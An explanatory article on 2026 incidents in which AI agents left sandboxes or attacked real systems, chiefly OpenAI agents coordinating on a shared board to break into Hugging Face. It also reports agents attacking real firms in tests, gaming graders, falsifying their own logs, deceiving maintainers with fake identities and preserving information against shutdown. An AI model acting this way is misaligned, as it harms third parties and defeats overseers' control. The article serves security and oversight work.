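# Should AI agents be treated as hostile? Sandbox escapes, the HAL comparison and security design

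## What is a sandbox, and what does it mean to trust or distrust an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, which takes many steps by itself towards a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent can open files, run programs, search the web and send messages, and it continues until it finishes the job or something stops it. In 2026, several AI developers and a British government institute reported that agents had left the environments meant to hold them, or had acted on real systems that were off limits, usually to finish a task.

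The reports prompted comparisons with HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills most of the crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). They also matter to engineers, who can either design a system as if the agent inside it were an adversary or treat the agent more like a new colleague. Both approaches use a few ideas from computer security.

### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot take actions by itself. The harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, instructions and limits, carries them out.

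Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in the checkout page of an online shop and then run the tests. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and a file to open. The harness opens the file and sends back the contents, and the model writes a correction. The harness then saves the correction, runs the tests and sends the results to the model. If two tests fail, the loop repeats. The programmer may watch every round, but may also watch none of them.

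Some of these steps need a credential, such as a password, key or token, that proves a right of access. The agent might need one to fetch the shop's private code and another to reach its test database. Security engineers have long followed a rule of least privilege, giving a person or program only the access that the task needs. That rule is harder to follow with agents, because they become more useful with more access. Krebs on Security (2026), a computer security news site, described an assistant called OpenClaw that works best with complete access to its user's digital life, including inbox, calendar, files and chat apps. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *How we contain Claude across products* that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, but that such access is now routine there.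 Its engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage an agent could do with the access it has.

### What a sandbox consists of

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep what runs inside it from affecting anything outside. The sandboxes in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) are virtual computers in the cloud. Software imitates a separate machine, and the agent acts on that machine rather than one people depend on.

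Outbound network control is a rule on which outside addresses a program may contact. OpenAI's technical report on the same incident describes this control and the isolation of the machine as separate mechanisms, so a perfectly isolated machine can still reach the internet freely if the network rule is loose. Anthropic came to see permission to contact an address as permission to do everything the address makes possible, including things that the people who approved it did not have in mind.

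Credentials need their own limits. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders its user has chosen. The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine, so nothing the agent does can leak them from it. Finally, logs record what the agent did. They don't block anything, but isolation makes them more necessary because it can also hide the agent's activity from the people responsible for security. Some of Anthropic's business customers found that their usual security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine.

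A sandbox with no openings would be the easiest to defend, but it would be useless for many tasks. Programmers build most software out of packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public collections. The agent working on the checkout page cannot run the tests until the shop's packages are installed. Other tasks require web pages. OpenAI put internal services between its agents and the outside. Agents requested packages from a service inside the company and never contacted the public collections directly. A second service could supply web content under central rules. The arrangement was meant to allow necessary installations, reduce direct contact with the outside, and make the work more reliable.

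The package service therefore had internet access that the agents lacked, and the agents could reach the service. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in it as a step towards breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Having such a service was an ordinary decision that followed from a threat model, a statement of who or what a system must withstand and what its designers assume those attackers can do. For its network controls, OpenAI lists the risks of uncontrolled outbound traffic, forbidden destinations and poor visibility of what a model was doing on the network. It does not list the risk of an agent attacking the package service itself. The standard precaution against such gaps is defence in depth, the use of several independent protections so that one failure does not expose the whole system.

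### Four events that share the name "escape"

Press reports use "escape" and "breakout" for events that differ a good deal.

In the strict sense, a sandbox escape means getting past a boundary that was in place and meant to hold. The Hugging Face incident qualifies because OpenAI had blocked internet access and the agents got out through a zero-day, a flaw that someone exploits before the software's maker knows about it. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, this was the only incident public by early August 2026 in which an AI broke out.

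An agent can also get out of a sandbox through a misconfiguration, a setting that leaves open a path its owners believed was closed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explained that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, although Fortune (2026) reported that the models "broke out" of an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, when in fact it did. Miner (2026), in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, attributes the initial failure to that mismatch, but adds that in one of the incidents Claude eventually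 recognised a system as real and did not stop. The misconfiguration does not explain how Claude behaved after it got out.

An agent can also misuse access that people gave it on purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August 2026 that agents in its tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Willison (2026), a programmer whose weblog collects such cases, quotes the institute's statement that internet access was a deliberate part of the set-up and "not due to sandbox escape".

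The word "escape" most readily brings to mind a fourth case, in which an agent leaves for good with a copy of the model. In the other three, the model's actions reach the outside world, but the model stays on computers under its developer's control, and the developer can still stop the run. To leave for good, an agent would have to take the model's weights, the large file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and get them running somewhere else. RepliBench, a set of tests published in 2025 by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides this into four parts: obtaining resources, copying out the weights, getting the copy to run on other computers, and staying there for long periods. Models at the time could do many of the components but posed no credible threat of completing the whole process.

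Nobody has reported a case of this fourth kind outside staged tests, but those tests are less reassuring than they were in 2025. In Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, agents copied a model onto other machines. The model's weights were free to download, so the agents did not have to steal guarded weights. In *Anthropic Warns AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate 2026*, Ganglani (2026) relays a warning from Anthropic that models may soon be able to install copies of themselves on new machines and keep running there without human help.

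*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. In October 2026, Sourbut wrote that the first two had happened while the other two remained hypothetical. Including breaking in is useful because the agent and the victim each have a boundary around them, and an agent can cross either one without crossing the other. OpenAI's agents broke out of one company's environment and into another's, while the Claude models broke in without having to break out.

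Each of these cases needs a different fix. An unknown flaw needs a patch and a second barrier behind the first. If the network was misconfigured, someone needs to check what it actually allows before the test begins. If the access was deliberate, a stronger sandbox would not have helped, and the options are to grant the agent less access or monitor it more closely.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the risks into three groups by where harmful behaviour might start, and the first is the user. Some users intend harm, while others carelessly tell an agent to skip a check they find annoying or to run a destructive command they do not understand.

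The second source is the model, when an agent does something harmful that no one asked for. In February 2026, an OpenClaw assistant began bulk-deleting the email of its user, Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. Krebs on Security reports that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Agents can also engage in reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, Anthropic has seen Claude search a project's past versions for the answers to a coding test. The company observes that more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

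The third is an outsider who takes over the agent. Agents read a lot of material written by strangers, and it reaches the model as text, just as the user's request does. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides instructions in this material to make the agent serve the outsider's purpose. One attacker put such an instruction in the title of what looked like a routine problem report for Cline, an AI coding assistant, and an automated agent that sorted the reports read it. According to Krebs on Security, the attack ended with OpenClaw installed on thousands of systems without their owners' consent.

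A file may leave the company because an employee asked for it, because the model took a bad shortcut, or because a web page contained a hidden instruction, and these cases can look identical from the outside. Training, instructions and filters influence what an agent tends to do, but Anthropic accepts that they will never work every time. Limits on the agent's environment restrict what it can do whatever the cause, provided that designers set them in the right place.

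### Why hacking tests run with safeguards off

Many of the 2026 incidents took place during tests of hacking ability. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Publicly released models normally run behind classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous activity. OpenAI runs its hacking evaluations without them because it wants to estimate the most a model can do before deciding what safeguards the released version needs. With the classifiers on, a low score could mean either that the model lacked the skill or that a classifier had blocked it. The AI Security Institute also disables developers' classifiers. Anthropic said it tests a model before release because "we don't yet know what it is capable of" (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*).

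The practice relies almost entirely on the sandbox. In the Hugging Face case, the models also lacked the standing instructions and automatic review that OpenAI's products have, and their assigned task was to exploit software. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that the institute's agents, with internet access and no classifiers, went after real targets. He is right that the conditions were extreme, and the incidents are not a reliable guide to what a coding agent will do in an ordinary office. But the testers had set practice targets, and no one told the agents to go beyond them.

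### Trust and distrust as ways of designing

The junior-staff model treats an agent as a new employee who gets supervised work and earns wider access. It relies on clear instructions, review of the results and a growing record of good conduct.

The adversarial assumption means designing a system to stay safe even if the agent inside tries to get around its limits. The system's safety depends on what the agent cannot reach, however well the agent has behaved so far.

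Products often combine user oversight with enforced boundaries. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could at first read files freely but had to ask its user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network, which depends on the user paying attention. Anthropic later added a sandbox, which sets a boundary within which the agent can change files in the project folder without asking, while the network stays closed by default.

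Treating an AI agent as hostile means designing a system to limit the damage the agent could do. An engineer can be polite to an agent and still deny it access to a customer database. This approach doesn't require believing that the model is malicious, since an agent under an outsider's control can do the same damage as one that goes wrong unprompted. Anthropic says it built Cowork's virtual machine to guard against the possibility that Claude will at some point misbehave, and it reports in the same article that its models have become better behaved on most tests. Similarly, a bank can require two signatures on a large transfer without accusing its clerks of theft.

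## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. The behaviour behind it had started by May, and OpenAI staff noticed parts of it three times before any agent got into Hugging Face's servers.

Three detailed accounts describe the break-in. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own side. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' records on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

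### The first signs, in training

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files in Google Drive, which it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a way to finish it, and tried to break into the company's package service, one of the few tools it could reach, to get online. The attempt failed but happened to leave a file on the service.

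Four days later another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy, and left a note on the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but from 13 May others found such notes and added their own. They could do this without exploiting a flaw because OpenAI had given them a shared credential for the service so that they could install software.

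By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the service, partly by using information from the board. Other agents, in an unrelated run that allowed limited web access, found six exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. They used these credentials to create a repository on the site and set up a small program there that relayed their web requests. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this episode to the July break-in, which came more than six weeks later, but both involved Hugging Face and the same kind of exposed credentials.

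The first missed warning came around the same time, when an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's August publications do not explain what the team concluded or whom it told. Training continued, and the research model that later drove the break-in was partly trained while the board and the route to the internet were open.

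### An alert, an outage and a partial repair

In June OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag test in which each agent has to exploit a known flaw in a program. On 26 June, agents taking this test exploited another flaw in the shared internal service and made themselves its administrators.

The next day a security monitoring tool raised an alert about probing inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service as an improvised message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. The alert may have been easier to dismiss because hacking tests are supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, but the message board was not part of the test.

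The agents kept control of the service for another week. Late on 4 July, their traffic overloaded it and it stopped working. After a monitoring alert on 5 July, incident responders found an unauthorised user account, altered settings and other signs that someone had gained administrator privileges. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flaw the responders had found and narrowed the kinds of request agents could send. It also reported the flaw to the service's maker. A rebuilt copy of the service came online early on 6 July, and the rebuild happened to erase the message board.

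The rebuilt service was still connected to both the agents and the internet. The leaders handling the incident, who decided what to repair, did not know about the message board, although one team had seen it in May and the on-call responders had identified it in June. The leaders also did not see the significance of agents communicating with one another, and they treated the outage as a break-in at one service. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

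OpenAI concedes in its summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but the technical report of the same day uses "could" instead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objected that OpenAI had published none of its employees' reasoning. This omission matters most for the advice of 27 June, because the responders already knew about both the board and the stepping stone.

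### From a request for help to a mass attack

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks, each in its own sandbox. Some had budgets large enough to run for days. A few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached a public web page outside the company.

Later that day, agents found a new way to leave notes on the rebuilt service. One of them, which later called itself PHASEONE10841, had decided that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

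On the morning of 9 July, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over PHASEONE10841's notes and began assigning work. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Most of this early work was an attempt to understand and fool the program that would mark the agents' test, and was unrelated to Hugging Face.

Also on 9 July, an agent that had gained control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network control blocked the connection, but the agent then got around the control by exploiting flaws in the shared internal service. Agents also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online without requiring a login. They later used it as a base outside OpenAI for the attack.

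On 10 July an agent found 14 exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and posted them on the board. Shortly before 05:00 UTC on 11 July, the same agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to return private files, including credentials for the company's production systems. After a second agent repeated the method and shared it, hundreds of others dropped their own projects and joined in. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period took part. At about 16:00 an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

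At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably shut them down, since the agents had not discussed a common deadline. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack. The remaining agents went on copying private data and code until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

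No person directed the attack, and no agent warned a person about it. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases where an agent considered alerting someone. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI quotes a few that refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". The agents also vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access. Such objections rarely stopped an agent for long. One agent hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

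### The scale of the attack

According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and working in groups and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

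Hugging Face counted the agents' actions by matching its own logs with some of the agents' logs, which it recovered from their outside base at Modal. The result, which *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length, covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. It starts two days before the break-in because it includes the preparations elsewhere. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze) lists 7,677 of the actions on 11 July.

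Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Hugging Face's timeline, most of the agents' actions failed. A human intruder might slow down or give up after so many failures. These agents could still succeed after thousands of failed attempts, because any agent that found a way forward could share it with hundreds of others within minutes.

### What they reached and what they left alone

The agents ran code on 41 of the production servers that process Hugging Face's datasets and took full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's private network, its cloud accounts and its internal messaging platform.

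The agents accessed much less customer content. Hugging Face found that they had opened five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related test. The only customer records they read were technical data about search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, and verified that its published software was clean. One agent modified a private code repository and opened a draft change, but the change never entered the company's released software.

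OpenAI reports that one GPT-5.6 agent copied a small number of rows from a private dataset into a public one, where anyone could have read them. In other cases, the agents encrypted the data they had taken before storing it publicly.

The incident also affected individual accounts at other companies. OpenAI counted four, each on a different service, that the agents had entered with exposed credentials. The agents used one as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the other two. Modal confirmed that its own platform was intact. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

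The damage was small compared with what the access allowed. One agent noted in its reasoning that a key it held could restart or delete running Hugging Face servers. It decided not to use the key that way, but kept using other stolen credentials. The agents were looking for help with a test, and deleting servers would not have helped. Agents with a different aim, or an outsider with the same access, could have done far more harm. Hugging Face still had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace many credentials and bring in forensic specialists.

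### How two companies found that they had the same incident

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, with the help of a system that uses AI to sort security signals. On 16 July it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributes the attack to an autonomous AI agent system running on an unknown model. By then, the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

Hugging Face's staff had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The attacking agents, meanwhile, ran with such safeguards switched off. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers.

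On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe. Meanwhile, agents inside OpenAI were still trying to subvert the company's test systems, as they had been since 9 July. This activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials linked to the package service. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, according to the timeline at the end of OpenAI's report, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. Some of them ran on a different internal model and used keys that earlier agents had left on the service. They also opened connections that may have exposed a limited part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.

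The alert of 19 July finally led OpenAI to halt the test. OpenAI already used monitors to read its models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but it had not applied them to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since put in place would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. When they contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials revoked, they learned that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. This was how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible, which Willison (2026) calls a favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's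 package service.

OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The first statement called the main model "pre-release", but a week later OpenAI clarified that it was a research prototype the company had never planned to release. The statement did not mention the message board or the warnings of May and June. OpenAI described the earlier activity in early August, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference.

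Schneier, a security expert, asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the American law against computer intrusion. He compared the case with the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that also got out of control and spread across the internet.

### The limits of the investigations

The main events are well established because Hugging Face's logs, including those it recovered from Modal, show the same credentials and accounts as OpenAI's internal network records. Interpretations of the agents' aims differ in places. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test, while Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that they were more interested in how it was marked.

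OpenAI's role has had less outside scrutiny. The company limited the METR and Redwood investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data the investigators reviewed came from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the training runs in May, the compromise of OpenAI's systems on 19 July, or the company's safeguards and handling of the incident. OpenAI's own report is therefore the only detailed source for what its staff saw and decided in May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but as an adviser to OpenAI.

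The investigators took no payment from OpenAI. They spent six days on its premises over three visits. By the end of the second visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. Before the third, OpenAI collected roughly 1,200 more, some of which overlapped with the first set. To check how complete the final collection was, the investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages from the board to their senders. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

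OpenAI also had the right to redact any non-public information before publication. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions marked in the text. The marked redactions include details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators could not run that model themselves to test their explanations of what it had done.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. This was far too much for the investigators to read, so they gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. Those agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. The investigators found a number of errors and expect that others remain. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, so it may have described their reasoning too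 charitably or made their teamwork look more impressive than it was.

GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified some entries about their own actions while looking for ways to deceive the program that marked the test. The falsified entries that the investigators found were all small, obvious experiments, but subtler ones would have been harder to spot.

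*The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) called the new details of the incident scary and the limits of the investigation terrifying. The findings on the number of agents and the order of events rest on records that the investigators could cross-check. The claim that agents almost never tried to hide from humans is weaker, because it depends on a model's search for deception in transcripts that other agents had tried to alter.

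## What other cases have been reported, and which were really escapes?

More than a dozen other cases became public in 2026. Only two of them, both at OpenAI, clearly involved an agent getting past a working boundary that nobody had asked it to test. In most of the others, the agent used internet access that people had left open by mistake or granted on purpose. Some of those agents did more damage than the two that escaped.

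### Paths left open by mistake

Anthropic began a review of its hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in. It looked at 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found six in which Claude had entered real systems. In four of the six, Claude entered the same organisation's systems, so Anthropic counts three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs actually had an open connection, so the figures can't show how often Claude attacks a real system when it can reach one.

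All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in environments from the testing company Irregular. A misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left the environments online. The prompt described each environment as an offline simulation and set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. The models ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring, but still had their safety training. Claude needed only basic techniques to get into the real systems.

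In the first incident, the invented company shared its name with a real web domain. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, had trouble reaching its practice target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considers the most serious harm it found. According to its written reasoning, the model eventually recognised the company as real in all four runs, and it carried on each time. Anthropic's overall explanation is that models that kept going assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but its account of this incident describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

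Claude Mythos 5 considered publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public collection of packages for the Python programming language. Early in the run, before it acted, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet around it was fake, partly because it did not recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, and partly because the systems correctly gave the year as 2026.

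Mythos 5 needed an email address to open an account in what it took to be a simulation. It thought getting one required a phone number, so it tried several ways of raising money to buy a number before it found another route. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages. Mythos 5 obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. When automated scanners began installing the package, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise. Anthropic concedes that the model's conduct fell short, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

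The third model, an internal research version, could not reach its practice target either. It scanned roughly 9,000 addresses and compromised one company's application. Later it noticed that the machine it had entered was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped without prompting.

Anthropic sees a pattern consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that the incidents were isolated and not a controlled comparison. That caution is justified because the three models encountered different evidence at different points. The best-behaved model also broke into a third party's system before it stopped.

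Irregular had run similar tests for other developers, and three more disclosures followed. OpenAI (2026) described a test in which one of its models exploited a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name. The model then found credentials and used them to operate the site. As in Anthropic's tests, the instructions wrongly stated there was no internet access.

Meta's case became public on 5 August. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported that the company's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached another company and, according to an unnamed source, changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed only that the model had exploited a vulnerability in an outside service after Irregular's misconfiguration put it online. According to a Reuters report carried by The News, Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that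 Anthropic had disclosed, and denied that it involved a sandbox escape. Two days later the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask about the company's containment and how it authorises reduced safeguards during tests.

Google did not confirm its own incidents until 18 September, although they happened in May and Irregular had told the affected developers in late July. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a capture-the-flag exercise. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google says the model stopped each time it realised that the company was real, and Kerns (2026) adds in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that it reportedly took no information.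 Those claims rest on statements to reporters. According to a news report quoted by Willison, Google had decided not to disclose the incidents because the model had stopped and had caused no harm. The Wall Street Journal then found out about them.

Four large developers have therefore had much the same accident, but all four cases involved the same testing company and the same kind of fault. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the fictional target also shared its name with a real company. Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the organisations affected, so the same one could be counted more than once. The cases are good evidence that models from different developers will attack a real system when told to attack a fictional one that is easily confused with it, but not that any of these models can break out of a sandbox or would try to.

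Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, also found an open path but attacked nobody. Frontier Security, an American startup that was testing the model, disclosed the incident. The startup had expected its test environment to prevent outside access. Security Affairs' *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* quotes its finding that the sandbox blocked most websites but left GitHub, a code-sharing site, accessible. Kimi K3 discovered this, downloaded the test's official files and read the answer.

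Frontier Security had built the environment with Inspect, free testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and described the fault as a leak in the sandbox. AISI called Frontier Security's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" because users of Inspect are responsible for configuring it. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute over who should have closed the path, in which neither side claims that Kimi K3 forced its way through. The case was reward hacking, but it still matters because anyone can download and run Kimi K3, whereas several of the models in the other cases were internal or experimental.

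Imprecise descriptions of these incidents spread quickly in August. The OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot as having "autonomously escaped controlled testing environments". Of the four, only OpenAI had a case that fits that description.

### Access that people had granted

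AISI's own incident began on 25 July, during a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are practice networks that imitate real ones. Seven models made 122 runs in total. AISI's *Incident Report* finds that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Some press reports gave the total as 17, which counts only Mythos 5. Most of the actions were part of one sustained line of activity by one agent.

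In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public open-source project that it seems to have wrongly connected with its task. It researched the project's maintainers, invented identities and sent emails under false names. When a user warned publicly that the code contained malware, the agent denied it. It then used a second fake account to vouch for the code, and timed the message to look independent. A maintainer refused the change. The suspicious user had opened the code in an isolated environment, which the agent briefly had access to. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that several cases came close to causing it and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

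The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol were much less serious. By OpenAI's account, the model reused a credential that another developer's agent had left in public, and it registered accounts with outside services. It also made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server held attack code meant for the practice range, but the set-up did not work and there is no sign that anyone outside accessed it. AISI counted both actions because the task did not require them and they involved real outside services. The 19 "unsanctioned actions" therefore range from opening an account to deceiving a volunteer.

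It is hard to say what the agents believed. AISI gave them internet access to download tools. The prompt listed the practice networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits, but gave no rules for using the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to think it could not solve the task within the intended limits. Agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour.

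AISI says it has mixed evidence on whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 had mistaken real scanners for part of a simulation, and it may have made the same mistake about the maintainers. But Anthropic's prompt had wrongly ruled out internet access, and AISI reports no such error in this case.

AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of an alert on 28 July. The alert came from its general security monitoring, three days after the activity started, because nobody had set up a monitor for the test itself.

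OpenAI's agents also misused ordinary web access during training. In May, agents working on research tasks discovered that they could edit a little-used German wiki, and they exchanged thousands of messages there over the following weeks. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes posts about getting around sandbox limits and preserving information in case individual agents were shut down. When the wiki's administrator began deleting pages, one agent created a backup page meant to outlast the others. OpenAI acknowledged the activity and classed it as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended.

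The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then checked its own sites. In a statement Willison quotes, it confirmed that OpenAI's agents had edited pages, tried and failed to exploit a public note-taking tool, and sent hundreds of thousands of data queries. Willison's best guess is that the same or similar agents were behind both episodes. Three of the four researchers who exposed the German wiki also reported that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public collection of software packages.

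Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had been active on outside websites, which it did not name. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the New York Times, in a report Willison quotes, that the agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. All 20 were incomplete, and the department did not process them. Submitting a form that is open to anyone does not require breaking through a security boundary, so a sandbox that permits web browsing would not necessarily have prevented this.

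The most politically damaging case concerned Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for Medicare statistics and opened public and non-public files, according to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. OpenAI told the agency responsible on 10 September, twelve weeks later.

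The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses officials' emails and texts to trace delays on the government's side too. The portal was restricted, so the model did break in, but it is less clear whether it first had to break out of anything at OpenAI. OpenAI's chief strategy officer later told the Australian parliament that the company had added monitoring so that staff can stop training if a model uses the internet in forbidden ways.

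### Agents that got past a working boundary

The first of OpenAI's two escapes happened during everyday research. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes failures during limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks. The company had asked the model to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Staff wanted the results posted only to an internal Slack channel, but the model left its sandbox and opened a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code, on the contest's public GitHub page.

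Forkast attributes the failure to a conflict of instructions. The contest's submission rules directed the model to the public page, but its operators' limits were meant to keep it away. The agent had an understandable reason to go there, but it had to get past a restriction to do so.

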